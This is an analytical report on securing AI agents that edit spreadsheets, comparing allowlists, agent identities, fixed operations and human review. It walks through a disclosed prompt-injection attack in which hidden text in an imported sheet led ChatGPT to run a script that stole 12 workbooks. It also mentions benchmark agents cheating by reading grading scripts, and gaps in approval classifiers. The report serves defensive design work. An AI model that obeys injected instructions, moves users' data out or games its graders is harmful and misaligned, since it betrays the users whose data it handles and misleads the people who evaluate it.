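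An allowlist that an administrator controls is stronger, because an agent cannot change it by editing a project. Google (2024) introduced one for Sheets and Apps Script and gave data theft as the reason. By default, functions in both products can send data to or fetch it from any address. Google's *Allow only certain external connections for Apps Script and Sheets* explains how to permit up to 1,000 addresses and block the rest, for the whole company or one department. The feature is available only in certain editions of Google Workspace. Before turning it on, an administrator can check six months of logs to see which addresses employees' scripts already use.

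Permitting a site also permits every page below it, so if anyone can open an account on that site, an attacker may be able to receive data there. The list of permitted sites also does not cover every way a script can send data out. A script with permission to send email could mail the forecast to a stranger without fetching any web address.

Workflow tools and agents also use connectors, ready-made links to other services. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes one setting for who may use a connected app and another for when ChatGPT has to ask first. Enterprise and Edu plan customers can vary access by role, while Business plan administrators turn an app on or off for everyone. For spreadsheets, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* tells developers to label suitable tools as read-only and non-destructive, and unlabeled tools might not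 appear.

Preferring read-only tools reduces accidental damage to other systems. It helps less against prompt injection, because a read-only connector can still bring a stranger's text into the session. The harm then depends on the agent's other permissions.

### The ChatGPT for Google Sheets case

In spring 2026, OpenAI released an extension that puts ChatGPT in a sidebar in Google Sheets. *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, by the security firm PromptArmor, describes a flaw that the firm reported to OpenAI on 8 May. Its demonstration closely resembles the analyst's first request. A user with an internal financial model imported an outside data set and asked ChatGPT to integrate it. Hidden text in the data set led ChatGPT to run a script that an attacker controlled.

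The script ran with the permissions the user had granted to the extension. It sent the financial model to the attacker's server, then found references to other workbooks and took those too, 12 in total. PromptArmor also showed that such scripts could edit workbooks, open a fake login window, or cover the ChatGPT sidebar with an imitation that recorded whatever the user typed.

Two controls that a careful user might have relied on did not help. The user had turned off the setting that lets ChatGPT apply edits automatically, so it should have asked for approval before changing the workbook, but the attack still succeeded. That may be partly because copying a workbook to a server is not an edit, although PromptArmor says the attacker's edits needed no approval either. The stop button in the sidebar also failed to stop a script that had already started.

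PromptArmor was slightly generous in calling the user's request benign, because it probably made the injection easier. A commenter in an online discussion of the flaw pointed out that the user had told ChatGPT to follow the step-by-step workflow in the imported sheet, which invited the agent to take instructions from the file. But people do make such requests, and the request's wording does not explain why one script could reach so many workbooks.

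PromptArmor does not explain how the script reached the other workbooks, and it is not clear from the consent screen either. In April, before the disclosure, the permissions listed for the extension on Google Workspace Marketplace were to view and manage spreadsheets "that this application has been installed in", to run third-party web content in sidebars, and to see the user's email address and personal information. A reasonable person could have thought the spreadsheet permission covered one workbook, or at most the few in which she had opened ChatGPT.

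That gap makes it hard to know which control would have prevented the theft. Google's administrator allowlist covers web requests from Sheets functions and Apps Script, but it might not have applied if the data left through web content in the sidebar. A company could still have blocked the extension with a setting OpenAI gives administrators.

PromptArmor wrote to OpenAI twice more, received nothing beyond the first automated reply, and published its findings on 27 May. Max, a member of OpenAI's security team, replied in the online discussion that the company's disclosure process had missed the report. He said OpenAI had since stopped the model from writing Apps Script, and that this change "should eliminate the risk" for people who had installed the extension. *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Found Exfiltrating Workbooks via Single Prompt Injection* (harumarx, 2026) dates that statement to 31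 May.

The extension's Google Workspace Marketplace listing showed the same four requested permissions on 31 May as in April, and so did a later copy of the listing, made when the extension had more than three million installations. OpenAI therefore closed this route by removing a type of code the agent could write, and left the extension's declared access unchanged. If somebody finds another way to run a script inside the extension, that script could have the same access.

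Max also promised that OpenAI would reconsider its sandboxing and review similar features in other products. OpenAI's help page for the extension does not describe the outcome or mention Apps Script or prompt injection. On that page, OpenAI advises users to check the extension's results and to duplicate important files before they start. It also explains that Codex, its coding agent, can edit an open Excel workbook from the desktop, using code and local files when needed. OpenAI has thus removed one kind of generated script from Google Sheets while supporting another kind of coding work in Excel.

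### Users who approve everything

Critics of permission limits object that users will grant whatever a program requests. An analyst who wants a merged forecast only has to approve the request on the consent screen to get it. She did not write the code and probably can't tell whether it needs access to all her spreadsheets. If she asks the agent, it may give a plausible reason for the access, especially if a prompt injection has already misled it.

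Google has tried to make refusal easier by letting users approve some requested scopes and decline others, a choice it has extended to web apps and add-ons (Google, 2025). If a script requests access to a calendar and a mailbox, the analyst can allow only the calendar. But a script will stop with an error if it lacks a scope it needs, and Google advises developers to have their scripts check for missing permissions and request them again. A user who refused the first time may then agree just to finish the job.

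The ChatGPT case also suggests that better user habits can't make up for a consent screen that doesn't explain what the code can do. Even someone who read the screen carefully would not have learned from it that a script could take 12 workbooks.

The objection is therefore strong against consent screens but much weaker against limits that an administrator sets, because the analyst cannot approve an outbound request from Power Automate or add a web address to the company's allowlist. Microsoft's container for Python in Excel avoids the problem by giving the code no token to misuse. A company should put its most important limits where neither the user nor the agent can relax them during a task.

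### A separate identity for the agent

Defenders of permission limits also reply that an agent should not borrow an employee's identity at all. Agents can connect to Google Cloud services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents access to tools. According to Google, an agent that connects under an employee's identity has the same permissions as she does on every resource, and the logs attribute its actions to her. For regular business use, Google recommends a separate identity with only the permissions the agent needs. A company can also bar that identity from tools that change important resources, even if the employee is allowed to change them.

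The analyst's monthly job is a good candidate for its own account. The company could let that account read the forecast workbook and post one type of entry to the ledger, but not open her mail or any other file. A colleague's edit to the forecast could still change the entry, but the ledger would show that the job, not the analyst, had posted it. The company could also disable the job's account without locking the analyst out of her own.

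Credentials matter as much as the account, because anyone who finds a copy of a long-lived key can use it, perhaps months later. Google does not let developers create such keys for its agent identities. It also ties each access token to one agent's certificate, so a thief who copies the token should not be able to use it elsewhere.

Short-lived tokens help less when the agent itself misbehaves. Some of Google's tokens expire after an hour, but a hostile script could copy many workbooks before then. Google's instructions for its Sheets server also describe refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access without asking the user to sign in again. A company that relies on short-lived tokens needs to know whether the agent can renew them by itself.

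A separate identity can also have too much access. Google lets administrators authorise a service account (an account for software rather than a person) to act on behalf of users across a company. If an agent used such an account, a single error could affect far more people than one made through the analyst's login. The benefit comes from giving the new identity less access, so somebody has to restrict its permissions, review them when the job changes, and close the account when the job ends.

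That effort is easy to justify for a job that posts to the ledger every month, but less so for a two-minute merge in a workbook that is already open. Current products often rely on the user's existing permissions instead. OpenAI says ChatGPT's connection to Google works within the user's own account permissions. Google's Sheets server, which is still in preview, also gives an agent the user's permissions, and its set-up instructions include scopes for reading the user's Drive and editing spreadsheets.

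Google has begun to distinguish agents from other software. Since 11 November 2026, its MCP servers for Workspace have rejected programs whose developers have not registered them as agents, according to a company notice in Releasebot's *Google Sheets Updates & Release Notes*. Registration may make it easier to apply special rules to agents later, but it does not narrow their access. The requirement also does not cover Apps Script projects that do not call these servers. A script that an agent writes and the analyst runs in the ordinary way still uses her authority, and the registration does not identify it as an agent's work.

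Even a carefully limited identity usually has access to whole files. Permission to edit the forecast workbook covers both the new column the analyst wants and the figures the board has approved. To allow the new column but protect the approved figures, a company has to control what the script can do to the cells as well as which file it can open.

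## The case for fixed operations instead of free-form code

A host application can control what an agent does to individual cells by offering it a menu of fixed operations instead of letting it write code. For each step, the agent supplies only an operation's name and inputs. The application accepts only certain kinds of input, such as a date or the name of an existing column, and then runs code that its developers have already written and tested.

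An agent limited to fixed operations can't hide anything in a script or break out of an interpreter, even if it has been tricked by a prompt injection. It can still pick the wrong operation or supply the wrong inputs, but simple rules can catch many of those choices. A bug in an operation could also do harm, but developers have to secure only a few dozen operations instead of whatever code a model might write.

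### One task done both ways

The analyst's merge might be a single thirty-line script if written as free-form code. The script opens the benchmark file, loops through the rows, finds the matching regions in the forecast, and writes a column of growth rates and a column of formulas. A checker would have to work out which cells the loop will change to protect the board's approved figures, and no checker can do that reliably for every possible program.

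The same job might take five fixed operations:

| Operation | Inputs | What a rule can check |
|---|---|---|
| Read a table | The benchmark file and two of its columns | The user chose this file, every rate is a number, and every region is on the company's list |
| Match rows | The region column in each table | Each region matches exactly one row of the forecast |
| Add a column | The forecast sheet, a position and a heading | The position is empty and outside the approved figures |
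| Fill a column | The new column and the matched rates | Every rate is between -50% and 100% |
| Compare two columns | The benchmark rates, the analyst's rates and "subtract" | Both columns hold percentages, and the result goes into empty cells |

Each check takes a few lines of ordinary code. None of the five operations can send the forecast to a web address. The rule about regions keeps out hidden text, much as splitting the merge into two scripts would. But false growth rates and an "Asia" that leaves out Japan can still pass the checks.

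The monthly ledger job suits this approach even better, because the company knows in advance what the job should do. One operation could take a month and an amount, and post that amount to a single account. Its rules could require that the amount match the forecast's total and that the month have no posting yet, so a job stuck retrying could post only once.

### Products that leave out scripting

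Claude for Excel partly follows the fixed-operations approach. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel*, it does not support macros, VBA or data tables (an Excel feature that recalculates a model for many inputs). It can sort and filter, edit pivot tables and charts, apply conditional formatting, and restrict what users may enter in a cell. It can open only the current workbook, and it warns the user before overwriting existing data. OpenAI is vaguer about its spreadsheet add-ins, where macros and VBA "may not be fully supported", but it also moved toward fixed operations when it removed Apps Script generation.

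Code may still run even when there are no macros. In *MBABench*, both companies' Excel add-ins were among the agents that pasted values instead of formulas, which suggests they did the calculations in another environment.

A small formula or expression language falls between a menu and full code. It lets an agent combine values, comparisons and a short list of functions, but it has no commands for opening files or contacting servers. Expressions in Google's Common Expression Language, which developers use for things like access rules, also cannot loop forever. In the merge, the agent could write an expression for "benchmark rate minus forecast rate, or blank if either is missing", where a menu might offer only subtraction. A checker could still list every column the expression uses. The protection depends on the program that evaluates the expressions, and such programs have had serious flaws.

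### Why many developers prefer code

A menu of operations short enough for a model to use will omit something the analyst eventually asks for. Excel has thousands of programmable controls, which tmobrien called far too many for any current model to memorise or control directly. Microsoft's developers therefore gave Copilot a condensed reference to Excel's features and let it write code. In *Code Mode*, a post for the internet company Cloudflare, Varda and Pai add that models have seen code from millions of real projects but only contrived examples of tool calls, the formatted messages an agent sends to request an operation. They give no measurements to support this.

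Code can also handle a large table without passing every row through the model. With separate operations, each result usually goes back to the model before the next step. In an example from Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, a script filters a 10,000-row spreadsheet and shows the model five rows. Another example, given as an illustration rather than a measurement, reduces the model's load from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. (Tokens here are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, which vendors charge for, not access tokens.) Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) reports a 53% cut in token overhead on identical tasks. Carey's *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare post, describes offering the company's entire programming interface through code in about 1,000 tokens.

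Keeping rows away from the model also improves security, since text the model never receives can't mislead it. A fixed operation can also return a short summary, but only if someone planned for that summary in advance.

A script is also a record that people can reuse. The agent can save working code and run it next month without making the same decisions again. A log of fixed operations could serve much the same purpose, and an accountant who doesn't program might find it easier to follow. Claude for Excel can keep a log of its actions on a separate tab.

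Anthropic acknowledges that code has its own costs, because it needs a secure sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls avoid.

### What the comparisons found

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, is the comparison closest to office work. It tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 174 tasks in a simulated software company and 480 professional tasks in banking, consulting and law. In one set-up, agents could only call fixed operations one by one, with 60 available for the company tasks and 20 for the professional tasks. In another, they had only a command shell, in which they could run almost any code. In a third, they wrote programs that could act only by calling the fixed operations. The table gives the average score and the tokens used per task.

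| What agents could use | Company tasks, Opus 4.8 | Company tasks, GPT-5.5 | Professional tasks, Opus 4.8 | Professional tasks, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fixed operations | 44.9%; 945,000 | 45.3%; 465,000 | 41.1%; 397,000 | 39.8%; 328,000 |
| Programs limited to fixed operations | 52.9%; 406,000 | 45.1%; 242,000 | 40.1%; 337,000 | 37.8%; 256,000 |
| Command shell | 69.4%; 264,000 | 67.1%; 377,000 | 48.5%; 215,000 | 44.6%; 176,000 |

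Agents scored higher and used fewer tokens with the shell than with fixed operations in every comparison. They completely solved about half of the company tasks with the shell, up from about a quarter with fixed operations. With Opus 4.8, the cost of a company task fell from $1.20 to $0.37.

The shell's lead was only 5 to 7 points on the professional tasks, which are more like the analyst's work. The company tasks include software engineering, where the gap was widest. The researchers also wrote the 60 company operations themselves, and these did not cover everything an agent could reach from the shell, so a more complete set might narrow the gap.

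The shell also gave agents more ways to cheat. During development, some agents took answers from the test's grading scripts, which were in a public repository, or read simulated coworkers' files instead of asking the coworkers. The researchers blocked both methods before the runs they reported. An agent limited to fixed operations could do neither unless one of those operations allowed it.

Programs limited to fixed operations used 15% to 57% fewer tokens than separate calls. They scored clearly higher in one of the four comparisons and about the same or slightly lower in the others. Mak and colleagues recommend these programs where security or compliance rules require a fixed list of actions, and recommend the shell where a company can isolate the code.

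Two other studies also let agents call the same operations either separately or from a script. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 309 short tasks. Eleven models did at least as well with scripts as with separate calls, but the average across all 14 was slightly lower with scripts (77.0% against 78.6%) because three older OpenAI models wrote scripts with broken line breaks. Scripts used fewer tokens only when a task needed more than about 26 calls. With separate calls, Claude Sonnet 5 made every call when a task needed 70 but never made them all when it needed 100, whereas its scripts did. The operations only returned their inputs, so the study measured whether models made the right calls, which is easier than finishing a job.

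*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested three fairly small models with downloadable weights in a mock business, using 42 operations that changed invoices, customer records and the like. Compared with separate calls, scripts cut token use by 70% to 90%. They raised the success rate from 86% to 99% for one model and from 36% to 56% for another, while the third model's gain was too small to be conclusive. However, the weaker models relied on descriptions of what each operation returns. Without those descriptions, the weakest model succeeded only 16% of the time with scripts, below its 36% with separate calls.

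These results suggest that a company can often keep fixed operations and still get much of the token saving. A rule built into an operation applies whether the agent calls it directly or from a script, but the script must run in a sandbox that blocks every route except those operations, as Cloudflare's does. That sandbox has no internet access of its own and holds no keys, and a supervising program adds the credentials to each call.

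Newer models may also lose less performance when they work in small steps instead of writing code. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) covers 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The best models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Code tools added 2 or 3 points at a half to a third of the cost. Current models can therefore do ordinary office tasks without code, although clicks are much harder to check than fixed operations because a click can do almost anything the program allows. Code may have a larger advantage in longer tasks. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled robots more successfully through code than through separate calls, which often failed because the agent used up its allowance of model calls.

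### Spreadsheet benchmarks

On short spreadsheet tasks, the best agents now make few mistakes. Copilot's Agent Mode scored 57.2% on the first SpreadsheetBench in September 2025. By June 2026 the top entry had scored 94.25%, according to GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%*, although some later entries used a verified set of 400 tasks instead of the original 912. GPT for Work, which sells a spreadsheet agent, reviewed the agent's failures and decided to strengthen rules such as checking that a range is empty or safe to overwrite before filling it with formulas. A fixed operation could run that check every time, whereas an agent writing free-form code has to remember to include it.

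Specialised tools may also make agents more accurate. In *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without*, Sigurðarson (2026) reports that an agent with software that calculates formulas scored 91.25% on the verified set. However, this is a vendor's account of its own product, and Mak and colleagues found no clear gain from adding fixed operations to a shell.

Complete business workflows are still difficult for agents. The best model in *SpreadsheetBench 2* used a shell and scored 34.89% overall, but only 12% on debugging tasks, where the agent must find errors without being told where they are. By September 2026, WPS AI's spreadsheet agent led the ranking with 50.86%, according to 张 (2026) in *从表格到教育医疗，国产垂类AI正跑赢国际大厂？*. On a subset of 30 difficult tasks, four commercial spreadsheet agents did no better than models with a shell, and the best of the four, Claude for Excel, scored 15.4%.

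The vendors don't disclose how their agents work, so we can't attribute those low scores to fixed operations. *MBABench* held the model constant and found that the AI companies' own graphical and coding agents both did much better than an agent the researchers had built, which shows how much the undisclosed software matters.

### When an operation becomes code

A fixed set of operations offers less protection when the operations accept broader inputs. A "set cell" operation is easy to check if it accepts only numbers and dates, but if it also accepts any formula, the agent can write code again. Some formulas fetch content from the web. Excel's LAMBDA feature also lets users define recursive functions, so a formula can in principle express any computation.

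Claude for Excel handles this with a confirmation pop-up for certain functions, including those that fetch outside data, run commands or reach files. The pop-up also covers INDIRECT, which builds a cell reference from text, so a checker can't always tell from the formula which cell it will read. The list of covered functions works like a blocklist, which names risky items and lets everything else through, so somebody has to update it whenever Excel gains another risky function. Anthropic's tests found edge cases in which an attacker could extract sensitive information through formulas. Anthropic tells users not to open files from untrusted outside sources with the add-in, which could rule out the analyst's benchmark file.

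A safer design would split "set cell" into two operations. One would accept only plain values. The other would accept formulas built from an allowlist of functions and check which columns each formula uses, so it would amount to a small formula language.

Other operations can be too broad as well. In Varda and Pai's example, the sandbox has no internet access, but one of the available operations fetches any web address. An operation's description can also be dangerous, because a model reads it. Rai found that a malicious description could completely control a model whose job was to choose operations for the agent. A rule that examines one action at a time would also miss operations that are harmless alone but can do damage together, such as copying confidential figures into a new sheet and then sharing that sheet.

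### A test that would measure the cost

To measure how much less useful agents are when limited to fixed operations, researchers would have to give the same model the same office tasks under different limits. Some agents would write free-form code in a sandbox, some would call fixed operations one at a time, and others would write programs that use only those operations, with or without a small formula language. The researchers should choose the operations before they see the tasks, because operations designed around the test would hide the problems that unforeseen requests cause.

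The tasks should come from real work. *Back to the Future* (2026) created 150 tasks by removing items such as formulas and charts from real users' workbooks and generating instructions to recreate them. A fair test would also need follow-up requests, since people often change what they want once they see a result.

The results should separate tasks that the menu made impossible from tasks that the agent got wrong despite having the operations it needed. A vendor can fix only the first problem by adding operations. The researchers should also count damage to cells outside the task and, as Mak and colleagues suggest, how much manual revision the work needs. A finance team might accept an agent that completes fewer merges if it never overwrites an approved figure, but none of these comparisons measured that trade-off.

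## The case for review, and what reviewers catch

The main argument for review is that only a person who knows the business can tell a correct transformation from a plausible wrong one. A rule can reject a growth rate of 900%, but it will pass a rate of 4% that belongs to the wrong region. Someone in the finance team knows that the company's "Asia" figure leaves out Japan, but may never have written that down where an agent could read it. Advocates of review want somebody to read and approve a generated script before it takes effect, as with any other change to important records.

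Review can mean four different things. In the analyst's merge, they would work like this:

- Approving a plan: before the agent writes any code, she reads a short outline, such as "match the regions, then add a column of benchmark rates". She can correct a wrong assumption, but there are no results to inspect yet.
- Approving each action: the agent pauses before a step, such as overwriting a column, and she allows or refuses it. The request may not show which earlier steps led to it.
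- Reading the code: she or a colleague goes through the script line by line. A programmer might spot an outbound request or a reference to the wrong column, but many analysts can't read code.
- Checking the effect on sample rows: she looks at what the script does to a few regions and compares that with what she expects. This takes no programming, but she can miss an error in the rows she doesn't look at.

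### Plans and confirmation prompts

Users of Copilot in Excel can approve a plan only if they switch to plan mode. Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel* explains that Copilot then writes a plan and waits for confirmation before starting work.

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes the Microsoft prototype behind this mode. Its planning agent can read the workbook but has no tools for editing it. The agent asks clarifying questions, then presents a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. The user can rewrite, reorder or delete steps, or run the plan only up to a chosen point.

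The researchers had 24 spreadsheet users do one task with the plan mode and a similar one without it. The users answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, but only 10 of the 24 users changed the first plan it proposed. With planning, 14% of their requirements came up after the agent had edited the workbook, compared with 41% without it. The users preferred planning, though the finished workbooks were similar either way.

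The study's tasks, such as drawing up a household budget or picking a film, have no single right answer, so it can't show whether plans help people catch errors. It does suggest that the agent's questions are more useful than the user's approval of the plan. If the agent asks whether "Asia" includes Japan, it can learn what it doesn't know. The analyst would probably approve a step that just reads "match the regions" without much thought. The prototype's plans also leave out technical details, so the analyst could read one and not learn that the script treats thousands as millions.

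Claude for Excel shows confirmation pop-ups for individual actions, even for functions that load an image or translate text. It also highlights every cell it changes and adds an explanatory comment, which helps the user check the changes afterwards. Anthropic advises against using it for audit-critical calculations without verification.

An approval prompt protects the user only if it appears and shows what the user is approving. In the Google Sheets attack, the script ran even though the user had turned off automatic edits. In another disclosed flaw, the prompt hid the formula.

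### Checks that run before a person looks

Software can examine a script before anyone spends time on it. A parser breaks the code into its parts, such as function calls and cell addresses, without running it. A few rules can then look for trouble:

| Check | What it looks for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network calls | Functions that contact a server, including any in formulas the script writes into cells | A formula that the script assembles only while running |
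| Disallowed functions | Any function that is not on the company's allowlist | Misuse of a permitted function |
| New permissions | Scopes that the last approved version did not have | Harm within the existing scopes |
| Writes outside the stated range | Changes to cells that the request did not cover | A cell address that the script calculates while running |

A checker that can't work out what a line will do should stop the script. The monitor that Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* follows this principle. It records where each file's contents came from and blocks an action if it breaks the user's policy or if the records are incomplete. In a test on office tasks, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. With one agent, it reduced the share of attacks that caused harm from 43.3% to 5.0%.

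Some newer checks use an AI model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether the company's coding agent may take an action. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A fast filter flags doubtful actions, and a slower step reconsiders them.

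The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as having the user's consent. This is a reason to ask the user, who knows what she meant to allow.

### How many errors people find

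Researchers have tested spreadsheet inspectors for decades, usually by planting errors and counting how many the inspectors find. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that inspectors found an average of 60% of errors across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. In one study it cites, people with more spreadsheet experience worked faster but found no more errors.

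Detection rates vary widely by kind of error. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, describe an experiment by Warren Anderson in which 65 people looked for 15 planted errors. The people found 37% on average, and 11 checking tools averaged 27%. About 57% of the people noticed a formula with the wrong range, compared with 9% of the tools. Only 15% of the people noticed a number stored as text, compared with 82% of the tools.

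Planted errors may differ from accidental ones, so Aurigemma and Panko also used 97 mistakes students had made while building income forecasts. Other students found 54 of them, or 56%. Two automated checkers usefully flagged an error in only 5 of 970 chances, even though the people judging the flags knew where the errors were and decided doubtful cases in the software's favor.

Most of these mistakes came from wrong ideas rather than typing errors. A formula can implement a wrong idea correctly, which leaves a checker little to detect. People found 48% of the wrong ideas and 69% of the typing errors.

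In a study of 50 working business spreadsheets, which Aurigemma and Panko also discuss, software found about 80% of the errors detected. However, the inspectors spent only about three hours on each spreadsheet and did not talk to the people who built them, so they may have missed many conceptual errors. All these tools are also old, and a current AI model might do much better.

These experiments support review up to a point, because people catch business errors that simple rules miss. But the participants' only task was to look for errors. They also inspected spreadsheets that people had built, and an agent may make different mistakes.

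Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested the claim about business knowledge more directly. They showed ten marketing and sales professionals plain-language accounts of eight AI data analyses, warned them that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus to the best performers. The participants still missed many serious flaws, including some that nobody noticed. One analysis tried to explain sudden peaks in sales but ignored holidays, a factor familiar to marketers, and most participants didn't object to the omission.

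The professionals were looking at data from a hypothetical television company. The analyst knows her own forecast far better, so she might do better. But a reviewer who knows a fact about the business may still not think of it at the right moment.

Better presentation can help people notice obvious flaws. One analysis tried only one price when it should have tested a range. Five of the ten people who read the original account noticed the flaw. In a second survey, Virk and Liu divided the account into clear steps, and eight of nine people noticed it. When they also listed alternative methods for each step, only four of nine noticed, perhaps because the alternatives were too technical.

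Microsoft researchers have built tools to help people check generated formulas. *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) describes one called ColDeco, which splits a calculation into helper columns with plain-language descriptions. ColDeco also groups rows where the calculation behaves the same way and shows one row from each group.

In a trial of ColDeco, 24 people each judged four generated columns, two of which had a bug that affected a few rows. They were right in 43 of 48 cases when the column was correct, but in only 20 of 48 when it was faulty. In 16 of the faulty cases, they ran out of time after seven minutes. They liked the helper columns, but these did not measurably improve their accuracy.

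Automated checks can make reviewers less thorough. Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Spreadsheet Debugging*, gave 59 people a spreadsheet with nine faults. People with no tool found 5.60 on average. Those with a tool that highlighted four of the faults found only 4.05, because almost all of them reported those four and stopped. A third group, who had the same tool with a prominent warning that it could miss faults, found 6.26, which was not reliably better than having no tool. A company that puts automated checks before human review should therefore tell reviewers what the checks don't cover.

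### How often users approve requests

People asked to approve an agent's actions nearly always say yes. Anthropic earlier reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

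The company had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was testing a feature it wanted to make the default, and testers may have cared less about a practice environment than they would about their own files. The fall during a session is still worrying, because an agent that edits workbooks all day could easily produce 50 prompts.

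Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. When a model handled the actions it judged safe and left the rest to the user, people blocked 53.9%.

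Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, although the tasks were different. They saw few prompts, each describing the action in plain language, but still approved about two-fifths of the actions that nobody had requested.

Fatigue is one likely reason, but there are others. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect pressure to finish work rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information for the user to make a decision.

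### Better prompts and a second reviewer

Advocates of review reply that these results come from badly designed review. They would show people a script's effects instead of its code, ask for approval rarely, and require a second reviewer when the stakes are high.

The evidence for showing reviewers an action's effects is promising but limited. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, half of which were unsafe. In one case, the user had allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The file name and recipient looked fine, so a reviewer could spot the problem only by connecting the request to an earlier step.

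Four groups saw different approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

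Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, from a log to a statement of the consequence, may also have helped, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment, the effect of that step could have been anything from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

For the analyst's merge, a useful review screen might show that the script adds 42 growth rates in an empty column, leaves the approved figures alone, contacts no server and finds no match for three regions. Software should produce this summary from what the script does, because the agent's description might be wrong. The screen should also show some rows that are likely to reveal problems, such as the unmatched regions and the highest and lowest rates. A comparison of the whole workbook before and after the change would show more.

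It is less clear that people are more careful when they are asked less often. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, which suggests that they pay more attention to larger decisions. But they may reject a plan because they want different work done, not because they see a danger.

Yan also let one group set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action. This cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked only 40% of the excessive actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Fewer prompts may help only if firm rules replace the prompts that are removed.

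There is better support for using a second reviewer. Gordon and colleagues recommend having one person generate the work and another help check it. They also warn against relying on a model to check its own work, and give the example of a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had supplied were real. ChatGPT wrongly confirmed that they were, and a judge later fined him.

Two reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors, so together they find fewer than they would if their misses were independent. If each independently found 60% of errors, both would miss only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, and together they would find 84%. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) estimates that even a group that checks a spreadsheet cell by cell finds only about 80%.

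Inspection this thorough takes a lot of time. Aurigemma and Panko report that commercial inspections average about 50 hours per person, with three to five people on a team. That is too long for a quick merge, but a shorter check by a colleague could be worthwhile for a script that will post to the ledger every month. The colleague should record her own findings before she sees the analyst's, or she may rely on them as Mukhtar's participants relied on the tool.

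### Tying approval to an exact version

Careful review achieves little if the script can change afterwards. Many approvals cover a name or a type of command instead of particular code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, where approval covers whatever the file contains. Anthropic reports that 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have rules that always allow programs such as Python to run, which in practice permits almost any code. Consent in Google Apps Script has the same weakness.

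*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) argues that if an approval does not name its effect, someone can use it to authorise a different one. A company can prevent this by storing a fingerprint of the approved script, which is a short code calculated from the script's text that changes if even one character changes. The system that runs the script recalculates the fingerprint each time and continues only if it matches the stored one.

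The reviewer approved more than the code, because the same lines could do something different with another benchmark file or with permission to open every workbook. The approval record should therefore also cover the inputs, the permission scopes, the identity the script runs under and the cells or accounts it may change. If any of these changes, the approval should lapse. The agent must not be able to edit the record, and nobody should be able to swap the file between the check and the run.

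For the merge, the company can fingerprint the benchmark file itself. That won't work for the ledger job, because it needs new figures every month. The approval for that job could instead specify the workbook, the columns and an expected range for the total, so that a total outside that range would send the job back for review.

Strict version rules create more approval requests, and too many requests make people careless. Reviewers should therefore see only what changed since the last approved version and the effects of those changes, because a one-character edit can turn thousands into millions. Agents should also leave approved scripts alone unless they have a reason to change them.

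### Testing review against automated checks

None of these studies shows whether human review of office scripts adds protection once a company has good automated checks. A trial could settle this by randomly assigning finance employees to three groups. The first group's scripts would go through automated checks alone, including a separate AI model that looks for business errors. The second group's scripts would also go to one reviewer, and the third group's to two reviewers who work independently. Some reviewers should not see the results of the checks, so that researchers can measure how much the others over-rely on them.

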